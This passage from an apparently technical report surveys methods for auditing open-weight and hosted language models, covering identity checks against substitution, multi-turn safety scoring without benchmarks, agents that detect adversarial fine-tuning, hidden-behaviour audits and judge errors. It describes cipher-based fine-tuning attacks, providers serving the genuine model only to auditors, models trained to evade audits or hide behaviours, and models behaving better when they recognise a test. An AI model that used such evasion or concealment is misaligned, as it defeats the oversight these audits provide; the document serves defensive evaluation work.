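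CertClaim compares how the agent works, such as how often it tests its code and how many calls it makes. It also sends separate prompts, called probes, that reveal more about the weights. For each configuration, it calculates how likely the evidence would be if the provider were honest. It rejects the provider's claim only if no single configuration can explain all the evidence.

Suppose a service's behaviour on tasks fits the real model with reasoning on (p = 0.30) but not off (p = 0.002), while the probe results fit the model with reasoning off (p = 0.40) but not on (p = 0.001). Each kind of evidence is consistent with the real model, but only under a different reasoning setting. CertClaim takes the lower p-value for each setting and doubles it to account for the two kinds of evidence. This gives 0.002 with reasoning on and 0.004 with it off. Both are below the usual limit of 0.05, so CertClaim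 rejects the claim.

Across 18 test settings, CertClaim had an average AUROC of 0.992 and detected 97% of substitutes at a false positive rate of 1%. The table compares it with IRIS for different kinds of substitute.

| Substitute | CertClaim AUROC | IRIS AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Model from another family | 1.000 | 0.794 |
| Another model from the same developer | 1.000 | 0.606 |
| Fine-tuned or abliterated version | 1.000 | 0.500 |
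| Quantized version | 0.998 | 0.483 |
| Merge with a related model | 0.877 | 0.698 |

IRIS did no better than guessing on fine-tuned and abliterated versions, a result that is especially relevant to safety. Its scores are low partly because it mistakes some of the honest services' configurations for substitution.

Lu and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of at most 5% and call CertClaim "valid" in all 18 settings, by which they mean that its measured rate is statistically compatible with 5%. On the main set of tasks, the rate ranged from 0% to 7.1%, depending on the claimed model. When they calibrated the same evidence on only the default configuration, they wrongly flagged 69% of the honest audits of Qwen3.5 27B, compared with 1.4% with the full list.

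CertClaim can also detect partial substitution, although Lu and colleagues tested larger shares than the 10% in the API-TAIL results. When a provider used a substitute for about a quarter of the traffic, one batch of tasks detected it in 71% to 100% of audits, depending on the claimed model. Four batches detected it in 87% to 100%.

A provider that recognises an audit can answer it with the genuine model and use the substitute for everyone else. When Lu and colleagues simulated a provider that did this for half of CertClaim's token-rank probes, detection of a 4-bit version of Qwen3.5 27B fell to 15%. A simple text classifier could recognise almost all of their artificial coding tasks, but at most 1.1% of those based on real software issues. An auditor should therefore use tasks that resemble the service's normal traffic. IRIS's requests for random digits may be easy to recognise because they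 don't resemble that traffic.

If the provider cooperates, the auditor can use a watermark instead. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) train small additions to a model so that it uses words from a secret set more often in its reasoning summaries. An auditor who knows the set can check whether a summary uses those words often enough. This verifies the summary but not necessarily the answer, which a different model could have written.

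### A genuine model can still be unsafe

None of these checks shows that the claimed model is safe. A hash would confirm that a copy of Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 or DarkIdol is genuine, but both models comply with almost every harmful request.

A provider can also change how a genuine model behaves without changing its weights. CertClaim's permitted configurations include system prompts that the provider adds, and these can make a model refuse more or less often. A service can therefore pass an identity check and still respond to harmful requests differently than the same model would on the deployer's own computer.

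The deployer also has to decide which changes count as a different model. In their tests, Lu and colleagues treated an official 8-bit version of Qwen3.5 27B as a permitted configuration but the official 4-bit version as a substitute. A deployer that tested a model's refusals at 16 bits may want to treat both the 8-bit and 4-bit versions as substitutes until it has tested them too.

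## Testing behaviour when no labelled benchmark exists

A deployer also has to test a model's responses, because neither an identity check nor an internal scan shows how the model will answer. DarkIdol, for example, passed AMS although it rarely refuses harmful requests.

The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a defined method for grading the answers. Many safety benchmarks are public, but a deployer may find that none fits its language, its line of work or the rules it must follow.

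### Why a public benchmark may not fit

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Norwegian public agency that wants a model to help people use public services. NorEval, a collection of 24 Norwegian datasets, contains nothing on safety, and a safety benchmark that covers twelve languages leaves out Norwegian. Deployers working in other languages may find a benchmark they can use. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, lists one that covers 14 languages and is based on regional regulations.

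An internal scan with English prompts can't stand in for one in a language such as Hausa. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along each model's English refusal direction, first in English and then in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The calculation resembles Hurtado's gap ratio, but it compares two languages in one model instead of two checkpoints. For Qwen2.5, the gap was 234 in English and 20 in Twi, or 8.6% of the English gap. The figure was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language in their main results. They didn't test whether the models refused.

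Testing with single questions can also miss harmful answers that a model gives over a longer conversation. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) cites a study in which translating a harmful request into a less common language had largely stopped working as a jailbreak, but conversations over several turns in the same languages still produced harmful answers 42% to 71% of the time.

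A benchmark's result also depends heavily on its grading rules. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports that 97% of answers to prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark counted as unsafe under that benchmark's own rules. Under the rules of four other benchmarks, the unsafe rates for the same prompts ranged from about 12% to 45%. A deployer can't compare its result with a developer's published figure unless both used the same rules.

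Public prompts also become outdated. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) modernised a 2024 benchmark and tested 14 models on both versions. On a scale where 1 means refusal and 0 means full compliance, the average score was 0.06 lower on the updated version, and DeepSeek V3.2's was 0.20 lower. Two commercial models kept perfect scores only because their providers' filters, which a download doesn't include, blocked every prompt before it reached the model.

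Models may also have seen the questions in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found base models that finish an answer and then write out more test questions that were not in the prompt. It counts 96% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, as leaked. This evidence concerns tests of ability. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) warns against attributing every drop in score on reworded questions to memorisation. The models it tested sometimes failed a reworded question after answering the original correctly, but sometimes did the reverse.

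### How SimpleAudit scores a model

Gautam and colleagues built SimpleAudit, a free program, to compare models when no suitable benchmark exists. It doesn't need reference answers, but it isn't label-free in the sense used here, because a judge model grades every conversation.

The deployer starts with a list of situations and kinds of request that the model may face, called a scenario pack, and a set of grading instructions, called a rubric. For each scenario, an auditor model plays the user and puts pressure on the tested model over several turns. A judge model then reads the conversation and grades it from 0 (critical failure) to 4 (safest).

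score = 100 × sum of grades ÷ (4 × number of scenarios)

Suppose one model gets grades of 4, 4, 3 and 0 on four scenarios, and another gets 3, 3, 3 and 2. Both get 11 of a possible 16 points, which is a score of about 69 out of 100. But only the first model failed critically, on one scenario in four. SimpleAudit therefore reports the critical rate, the share of scenarios graded 0, next to the score.

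Because the models' outputs are partly random, SimpleAudit runs the whole pack several times (ten in these tests). Two scores are comparable only if the pack, rubric, auditor model, judge model, number of turns, sampling settings and number of reruns are the same. The whole audit can run on the deployer's own computers, which matters to organisations that are not allowed to send their data elsewhere. One run used 422,000 tokens on average, so comparing two models with ten runs each takes about 8.4 million.

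### Three checks that replace correct answers

Without correct answers, a deployer needs another reason to trust the score. Gautam and colleagues proposed three checks and ran them on eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and law. They tested Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, each in an official and an abliterated version. Qwen3.5 models of the same three sizes, and one with 122 billion parameters, served as auditor and judge.

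A useful score has to fall when a model is known to have lost its refusals. With the two largest models as auditor and judge, the chance that a run of the official model scored higher than a run of its abliterated version (the AUROC) was between 0.89 and 1.00. This isn't a detection rate for unfamiliar checkpoints. The test has only three pairs of models, all from one family, and abliteration is a drastic change. A quantized copy that complies with 6% more requests would be much harder to tell from its original.

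The score also has to depend more on the tested model than on the auditor and judge. Gautam and colleagues swapped all three and measured how much each choice moved the score:

partial η² = variation due to one factor ÷ (that variation + unexplained variation)

The result was 0.518 for the tested model, 0.284 for the auditor and 0.246 for the judge. These values needn't add up to 1, because each compares a single factor with the unexplained variation. The tested model accounts for 0.518 ÷ 0.482 = 1.07 times as much variation as is left unexplained, and the auditor accounts for 0.40 times as much. The tested model therefore accounts for about 2.7 times as much variation as the auditor.

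Adding GPT-5 to the possible auditors and judges shrinks that margin. The values for the tested model and the auditor are then about 0.46 and 0.39, so the tested model is only 1.3 times as important as the auditor. A deployer who changes the auditor can easily mistake the effect for a difference between the tested models.

Finally, scores have to be consistent across repeated runs. For the official models, a scenario's score in a single run typically differed by 8.3 points from its average over all ten runs. The average of nine runs differed by only 0.9 points, and Gautam and colleagues conclude that an average over ten runs is stable to within about a point.

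This comparison is too optimistic because the ten runs include the nine. Leaving out one run moves the average by only a ninth of that run's distance from it, or about 0.9 points for a run 8.3 points away. The change would be this small even if the scores were still far from settled. Judging from the spread of single runs, the average of ten fresh runs would typically fall about 3 points from a scenario's long-run average. The average over a whole pack should be steadier.

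The checks can reject a score, as shown by a test on Petri, Anthropic's tool for exploring how a model behaves, which grades conversations on 38 scales. The "concerning" scale passed all three checks. The scale for unprompted bizarre behaviour depended mainly on the tested model, as it should, but its AUROC was 0.39 and 0.54 for the two larger pairs, no better than guessing, so it was measuring a real difference between models that had little to do with safety.

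### Choosing the auditor and judge models

A small judge model takes little compute to run but misses serious failures. Of the conversations that GPT-5 graded as critical or high in severity, a 4-billion-parameter judge graded 44% as low or safe. The 35- and 122-billion-parameter judges did so for about 10%, and GPT-5 itself did so for 4% when it graded them again. These figures measure agreement with GPT-5, which can also be wrong.

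An auditor can be too strong for this purpose. When GPT-5 played the user, it made even the official models fail so often that their scores bunched together near the bottom and the test no longer distinguished between them. Gautam and colleagues advise matching the auditor's ability to that of the models under test, and using the same model as auditor and judge by default.

### A comparison in Norwegian

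Gautam and colleagues then compared two model families, Borealis and Gemma 3, on 36 Norwegian scenarios with five turns each. The table gives averages over ten runs. Higher scores mean safer behaviour, and a negative difference in the critical rate favours Borealis.

| Size | Borealis score | Gemma 3 score | Difference in score | Difference in critical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 4.6 | 3.8 | +0.8 | −2.5 |
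| 4B | 27.9 | 13.7 | +14.2 | −23.9 |
| 12B | 42.3 | 35.3 | +7.0 | −4.7 |
| 27B | 43.7 | 37.6 | +6.0 | −7.5 |

Based on the spread between runs, the 6-point difference at 27B has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, so it is probably real for these 36 scenarios, but a different set could change it. Scenarios about language were an exception to the overall result. On these, Borealis 27B scored slightly higher than Gemma but failed critically more often, so the safer choice depends on which measure the deployer cares about.

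No score here shows that a model is safe enough. Even Borealis 27B, the best of the eight, failed critically on 15% of scenarios.

In a further test, Qwen3.5 4B averaged 68 on three English packs and Gemma 3 27B averaged 22. On four Norwegian packs the order reversed: Qwen averaged 23 and Gemma 44. The packs were not translations of one another, so their different subjects may explain part of the reversal, but the English ranking would have misled a Norwegian agency that relied on it.

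The natural comparison for a suspect checkpoint is the official original, tested on the same pack. SimpleAudit's first check validates this comparison, which also adds longer conversations to the paired test for quantized files.

### Auditing agents that read the training data

SimpleAudit tests every model on the same things, whereas an auditing agent chooses its tests as it goes. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) designed one in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* for companies that let customers fine-tune their models and want to catch misuse before the fine-tuned model is deployed.

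The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, can read the fine-tuning data and query the versions of the model from before and after fine-tuning. It can also run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either as written or adapted to what it found in the data. It then gives a risk score from 0 to 10.

Egler and colleagues tested an auditing agent on eight attacks and five harmless fine-tunes of OpenAI models, in over 1,400 audits. They chose attacks whose individual training examples look harmless. One teaches the model a cipher, so that it answers harmful requests only when they are encoded. Another hides harmful examples in an ordinary dataset, where they make up 1% of the data. In one audit, the agent worked out a cipher from three training examples, used it to ask how to make a bomb, and decoded the fine-tuned model's harmful answer.

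| What the agent could use | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Standard benchmark | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Data, questions and adapted benchmark | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| The same, plus summaries of all the data | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
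| All of these, plus running code | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

The main result is a 56.2% detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. Each row of results includes 100 audits of harmless models, so 1% is a single audit. When the agent cannot run code, the detection rate at 1% false positives falls to 4.2%, but the rate at 5% false positives barely changes. The 56.2% figure therefore depends on how the agent scored one or two harmless audits. The 100 audits also cover only five models, which is too few to predict the false positive rate on other models.

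Someone who downloads a third-party checkpoint usually doesn't have its training data. The uploader may offer some, but the deployer can't easily confirm that it is complete. Without the data, only the first two rows of the table apply, with detection rates of 1.4% and 19.4%. Egler and colleagues didn't test the combination of questions and the benchmark without the data. The agent needs the data mainly to find the code, trigger or system prompt that sets off the harmful behaviour.

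The low rates apply to harmful behaviour that someone has hidden. An ordinary benchmark would reveal a checkpoint that complies openly with harmful requests, as most uncensored models do.

The agent often gave the harmless fine-tunes high risk scores, sometimes because their refusals had weakened, as in a model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text. A company screening for attackers counts such a score as a false alarm, but a deployer would want to know that the refusals had weakened.

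Repeating the audit improves detection. When another agent reviewed ten audits and then investigated further, it detected 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, using only the training data and questions. A single agent with the same tools detected 5.6%. Each audit costs about $1, so running ten is affordable.

### Newer audits that do without the data

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested an agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, that had no access to training data. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained it not to admit the behaviour. The agent investigated a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

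With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of audits. The best extra tool, which removes the chat format and has the model continue many different pieces of raw text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examine the model's internals helped less. On the hardest group of models, the average across tools was only 22.2%. All 56 models had a behaviour to find, so the results include no false positive rate. None of the 14 behaviours is a loss of refusals.

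*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to lost refusals. It introduces a small add-on trained to make a fine-tuned model describe what its fine-tuning taught it. An agent with the add-on succeeded in 59% of audits on the same 56 models. The researchers also tested the method on nine models trained to comply with harmful requests in code. It identified the behaviour in 57.8% of attempts, and at least once for seven of the nine models.

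The add-on needs no data from the suspect model's maker, but it works only on fine-tunes of the model it was built for, and building it takes hundreds of fine-tunes with known behaviours. It also produces false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues used it to look for models that deliberately underperform on tests, it reported this behaviour in 33.0% of answers from two models that had it and in 15.8% of answers from models with other problems.

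*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) describes a method that needs only the outputs of the suspect model and its original. The method finds the tasks on which the two models' next-word probabilities differ most, then searches the suspect's answers on those tasks for wording that recurs but never appears in the original's answers. The paper evaluates it on 216 models trained to insert a particular name, place or sentence. A model that has stopped refusing may have no such wording, so the method could miss it.

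Two other recent proposals do not require provoking the behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looks for signs of the behaviour in the model's activations on ordinary prompts. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains a small part of the suspect model on a behaviour and uses the speed of learning as a clue that the model already had it.

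### Errors by judge models

Most of these tests rely on a judge model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four widely used safety judges with 6,642 human labels and found them little better than chance. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, one judge correctly classified about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's.

The test was deliberately hard. People labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, and by the paper's counts 22% of those answers were harmful. The set contains few plain refusals, which judges grade easily, so the result applies more to jailbreak tests than to judges in general. It also shows that agreement between judges, a common safeguard, is less reliable than it seems, since on some kinds of request the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

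*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a milder case. Its judge agreed with human experts on 234 of 270 answers, missed 26 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 10. The paper's other figures imply about 194 harmful answers, so the judge missed about 13% of them. The paper describes this as one violation in ten, but 26 is about 10% of all the answers, not of the harmful ones. Kaya's judge also undercounted harm, measuring a shift of 6.2 points when the human labels showed 19.4.

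A judge's accuracy also depends on the subject of the test. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges better at spotting violent content than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qwen3Guard-8B, which is from the same family as Hurtado's main judge, classified 91.0% of public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. It may have seen the public prompts in training, though the new ones were also subtler.

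Comparing two models removes some of this error. If the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both, then:

observed difference = true difference × (share of harmful answers flagged − share of harmless answers flagged)

Suppose a judge flags 80% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones, whichever model wrote them. A true difference of 20 percentage points between two models' rates of harmful answers then shows up as 20 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 14 points, which is smaller but in the same direction. The assumption of equal error rates can fail, because one model's style may be harder to grade, as the results for Llama and Gemma suggest. It is safer for a checkpoint and its original, which tend to write alike, than for two unrelated models.

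A deployer can estimate the judge's error rates by hand-labelling a sample of both the answers it passed and those it flagged. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a way to include these rates in the final estimate and let them differ between groups of answers. Human labellers can also disagree. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), two people who labelled the same 100 items reached an agreement score of only 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At least two people should therefore label the sample and settle their disagreements.

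### Models that behave differently on tests

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass even a perfectly graded audit. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open-weight models to tell test conversations from real ones, and 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3 14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Much of this ability seems to come from recognising the format of benchmark questions. When the researchers separated format from purpose, the best AUROC fell to 0.622.

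Nayan and colleagues also measured how often 35 models complied with 200 harmful requests, with and without an added sentence. Average compliance was 18.0% for the plain requests, 13.2% when the sentence said that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. The last result counts against their conclusion that test results overstate how safely a model behaves in use. If these models behaved more safely in tests, saying that the situation was real should have raised compliance.

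The experiment shows that small changes in wording matter. Calling the situation hypothetical raised Qwen2 7B's compliance by 30 percentage points. A deployer should therefore test with the system prompt and the kinds of request the model will receive in use.

Comparing a checkpoint with its original gives some protection against results skewed by models recognising a test, because both models receive the same cues. The comparison fails if someone has trained the checkpoint to recognise tests and refuse harmful requests only during them. SimpleAudit has no specific defence against such training, while Petri's second version includes some. The deployer can make the training less effective by writing its own scenarios, basing them on real traffic and keeping them private.

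## Deciding whether to deploy from imperfect audit results

Every audit described so far flags some sound models and passes some degraded ones. The right conclusion from a result depends on those error rates and on the prior probability that the checkpoint is degraded.

### What a flag or a pass means

Suppose a company scans 1,000 candidate checkpoints, 5% of which are degraded. The scan has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 11%, the figures Hurtado measured on held-out model families. It flags 45 of the 50 degraded checkpoints and about 105 of the 950 sound ones. The second row of the table shows the same scan when half the checkpoints are degraded.

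| Degraded before the scan | Flagged | Degraded among the flagged | Passed | Degraded among the passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150 | 45 (30%) | 850 | 5 (0.6%) |
| 50% | 505 | 450 (89%) | 495 | 50 (10%) |

Seven in ten flags are false alarms when degraded models are rare, but few of the models that pass are degraded. When degraded models are common, almost every flag is correct, but one in ten of the models that pass is degraded.

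A deployer with a different starting estimate can work with odds, the number of degraded models for each sound one:

odds after a flag = odds before × detection rate ÷ false positive rate

odds after a pass = odds before × (1 − detection rate) ÷ (1 − false positive rate)

A flag from this scan multiplies the odds that the model is degraded by 0.90 ÷ 0.11 = 8.2, and a pass multiplies them by 0.10 ÷ 0.89 = 0.11. The starting odds are usually a guess, because the published counts mostly cover models whose uploaders advertise the change. For example, 10a Labs identified about 1.4% of the models in the RichardErkhov account as copies of uncensored ones. If that were the true rate, a flagged file from the account would have about a 10% chance of being degraded.

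The error rates are also uncertain. Hurtado's false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. If 5% of checkpoints are degraded, 61% of flags would be correct at the low end of that range and 18% at the high end.

The models may also have lost their safety in ways that Hurtado's test didn't cover. Suppose half of the 50 degraded checkpoints have a kind of damage the scan can't detect, so it flags them no more often than sound ones. About 25 degraded models would then pass instead of 5, and a model that passed would have a nearly 3% chance of being degraded.

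Hurtado recommends reviewing flagged models by hand instead of rejecting them, so a false alarm takes some time to check but doesn't block a release. In Messenger's tests, giving a model 20 harmful requests took two to three minutes on a data-centre graphics card. At that rate, reviewing the 150 flagged models would take 5 to 8 hours, and testing all 1,000 would take 33 to 50. The scan saves a lot of work for a platform with thousands of models, but a deployer with one candidate can test it directly.

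### Why a second scan may add little

The company could run a second scan on the 850 models that passed the first. If the second scan has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first scan's, it will find four or five of the five degraded models and wrongly flag about 93 sound ones. But if it detects only one in five of the degraded models that the first scan missed, the company will review the same number of false alarms to find a single degraded model. If both scans miss the same models, the second will find none.

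The value of a second scan therefore depends on how often it detects models that the first one missed, which can be far lower than its overall detection rate. For example, AMS's two checks both missed DarkIdol because they measure the same middle-layer activations, whereas testing the model's responses to a few harmful requests would have exposed it.

Hurtado reports a correlation of −0.41 between the activation gap ratio and the first-direction share, and gives this as a reason to combine them. However, a low gap ratio and a high share are both suspicious, so we would expect a negative correlation even if the two signals caught the same models. Some edits can be detected only from the weights, which is better evidence for combining the signals.

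A company that can't review 150 models could review only those that both scans flag. If the scans' errors are independent, this would narrow the list to about 52 models, 78% of them degraded. But it would miss nearly 10 of the 50 degraded models, twice as many as one scan alone would.

### One checkpoint from intake to decision

Suppose a housing association wants a model to help answer tenants' questions. It finds a 4-bit version of a fine-tuned model. The uploader says the model is based on the official Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but hasn't published the training data.

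| Order | Check | Time and hardware | What a bad result justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Download the parent from its developer, verify any signature, and record the hash of the 4-bit file | A 16 GB download, no graphics card | Investigate: without a trusted parent, the comparisons below mean little |
| 2 | Check that the file works and that its weights are related to the parent's | Minutes | Reject, unless the uploader can name the real parent |
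| 3 | Scan with AMS | 10–40 seconds on a data-centre card | Investigate |
| 4 | Run Hurtado's audit, if the uploader has a 16-bit version | One workstation; Hurtado used one with 64 GB of memory | Investigate, or reject if the result suggests abliteration |
| 5 | Compare the file's answers with the parent's | A few hours on one card, plus grading | Repair or reject |
| 6 | Test longer conversations on the association's own subjects and in its tenants' languages | Hours, plus grading by hand | Repair or reject |

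The association should also ask the uploader for the 16-bit version at the start. It needs that version for Hurtado's audit, for any repair, and to find out whether any loss of safety training came from fine-tuning or rounding.

To run AMS on a 16-bit model of this size, Messenger recommends a graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory, and says a 4-bit copy needs a quarter to half as much. Because the parent passes, a critical score would mean that the fine-tune changed something. Messenger advises blocking or escalating a model with that score.

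A failed comparison of refusal directions would be less informative, because the uploader has openly changed the model. Han and Takahashi measured cosines from 0.18 to 1.00 between the official Llama 3.2 1B and its public derivatives, and they advise against using this measurement to decide whether to load a repair. A pass on both AMS checks only means that the association should go on to the next step.

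Hurtado's audit reports its two signals separately, which helps with the review. If the gap ratio is low and the first-direction share is high, the file looks abliterated, and the association should probably reject it because the uploader described it as an ordinary fine-tune. A high share with a ratio near 1 suggests a narrow edit that may be harmless. If both are low, ordinary training may have weakened the refusals, and a repair might work.

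Passing the audit isn't enough reason to deploy a model. Hurtado trained a small Qwen model to evade the audit, and it gave unsafe answers to all 20 test prompts while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 59% to 58%. The model's first-direction share was 0.29 and its gap ratio was 1.82. A reviewer might notice that the ratio was well above 1, but a model trained to refuse more could also have a high ratio.

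The paired test of answers should carry the most weight. Suppose the association uses 400 harmful prompts and decides beforehand to accept a rise in compliance of no more than 5 percentage points. The parent complies with 32 prompts (8%) and the 4-bit file with 96 (24%). The file alone complies with 70 prompts, and the parent alone with 6. The rise is (70 − 6) ÷ 400 = 16 points, with a margin of error of about 4.4, so the file clearly fails.

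To find the cause, the association also makes its own 4-bit copy of the parent. The copy complies with 36 prompts (9%), so rounding probably isn't the main problem. It still could be, because a fine-tuned model's weights round differently from its parent's. Testing the 16-bit fine-tune would show whether it is. Running the prompts on the parent, an 8-bit control and both 4-bit files would take about three to four hours at Messenger's speed, or less if the computer processes several prompts at once.

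If rounding is the cause, the association can make an 8-bit copy of the fine-tune, which would take about 8.5 GB instead of 4.5 GB. Adding only a few bits may not help. Kaya tried a format that stores some weights with 6 bits and the rest with 4, and Qwen2.5 3B's compliance rose by 8.0 points, compared with 6.2 for the standard 4-bit format.

If fine-tuning is the cause, the association can try Han and Takahashi's adapter on the 16-bit version. Computing the directions for their small models took about 6,000 prompts and one or two minutes on an older data-centre card. Too strong a setting can ruin a model's output, as one version of the adapter did with Qwen at full strength, so Han and Takahashi check for ruined output on a small set of prompts. The association would then have to quantize the repaired model and repeat the paired test, because the new file has new rounding errors.

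It may be simpler to reject the file and use the official parent, with a suitable system prompt or a fine-tune on the association's own data. That also avoids the risk that a file passes every check but still contains a backdoor, since without the training data even an auditing agent misses most hidden attacks.

If the measured rise were instead 3 points with a margin of 4, the true rise could be above or below the limit, and the association should test more prompts. Testing four times as many would halve the margin. The association could deploy the file for this low-risk use if the whole range were within the limit, the file answered harmless requests as well as the parent, and it passed the longer conversations.

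The audit and the paired test may also conflict. If 5% of checkpoints are degraded, a flag from Hurtado's audit raises the chance that a particular checkpoint is degraded to 30%. If the paired test catches 90% of degraded models, wrongly fails 5% of sound ones, and makes mistakes independently of the audit, a pass lowers that chance to about 4%. The checkpoint is then about as risky as an untested one, which may be acceptable for drafting letters but not for giving medical advice.

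### Judging how serious a failure would be

How large a rise in compliance a deployer can accept depends on what the model could help someone do. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate this by multiplying two measurements:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on dangerous subjects × compliance rate

The accuracy score comes from nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. They test knowledge that could be useful for an attack but are harmless themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The program records whichever of the four answers the model gives the highest probability, even if the model would have refused to answer. To measure compliance, a judge model grades the tested model's responses to 1,111 openly dangerous questions on the same subjects.

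If a model is 60% accurate and complies with 5% of dangerous requests, its score is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. If it loses its safety training and complies with 90%, the score rises to 0.54. The difference, 0.51, is its safety gap.

Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap widens as models get larger. In five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights, accuracy on biology rose with size from about 55% to 85%. With safeguards in place, the models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, and all but Llama 3.3 70B scored below 0.05. Without safeguards, they complied with up to 95% of the requests, and their accuracy hardly changed. Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights showed the same pattern.

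The formula probably understates the effect of size, because guessing alone gives an accuracy of 25%. A model that complied with every request and guessed every answer would score 0.25. If the Llama accuracies are rescaled so that guessing scores zero, 55% and 85% become 40% and 80%. On this measure of knowledge, the largest model scores twice as high as the smallest, compared with about one and a half times as high on raw accuracy.

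A deployer should therefore tolerate less of a rise in compliance from a large model than from a small one. The original model's low score doesn't indicate how much harm it could do without its safety training, because the scores of intact models barely depended on size. These model families are also old by December 2026, and newer ones may contain more knowledge.

Dombrowski and colleagues call the score a proxy, since a model that does well on multiple-choice questions may be worse at answering dangerous questions. The score also covers only weapons and cyberattacks. A tenant in distress is more likely to suffer from bad advice about self-harm, which a small model can give as easily as a large one. The housing association should therefore check which test prompts the file newly complied with, as well as how many.

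### Changes after the audit

An audit result applies to one set of weights in one configuration. Someone can later load a LoRA adapter or change the system prompt while the original file and its hash stay the same. A host can switch to a smaller quantization format or a different model without telling its customers.

A deployer running its own copy can limit these risks by recording hashes of the weights, adaptors and chat template, along with the system prompt and serving software version, and repeating the paired test if any of them changes. Messenger suggests regular AMS scans to catch an insider who alters deployed weights, but checking the hash is faster and catches any change to the file. Customers of a hosted service can't check hashes, so they have to repeat identity tests and a sample of their harmful prompts.

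In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain that outsiders rarely catch such problems because open models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution in several countries, without central monitoring. Developers also can't recall copies. When testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done so for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A deployer therefore has to watch for warnings about its model and replace its own copy.

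Casper and colleagues also warn that anyone who has the weights can easily switch off filters that run outside the model. This matters less when users reach the model only through the deployer's server, because the deployer controls the filters there. A deployer that gives customers the model to run themselves loses that control, so it should test the model both with and without filters.

### What European law asks of deployers and modifiers

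The European Union's AI Act assigns most duties for a general-purpose model to its provider, the organisation that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, they only have to document their own changes and new training data.

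If the original model's training computation is unknown, the limit is a third of 10²³ operations (WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). For models that pose a systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable ones, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less computation than these limits. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so fine-tuning 8 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 1/70,000 of the lower limit. Abliteration involves no training. Someone can therefore remove a model's refusals without becoming its provider under this test, which depends on computation, not on the effect on safety.

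The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers. Providers of free and open-source models may be exempt from giving documentation to companies that build on those models, unless the model poses a systemic risk. A deployer may therefore have to find out for itself what the provider would otherwise have told it.

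A company that builds a model into a product is responsible for that product's compliance, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A July 2026 EU amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems in uses such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. AKOS adds that the EU did not postpone the transparency duties for systems that interact directly with people, which would include a tenants' chatbot.

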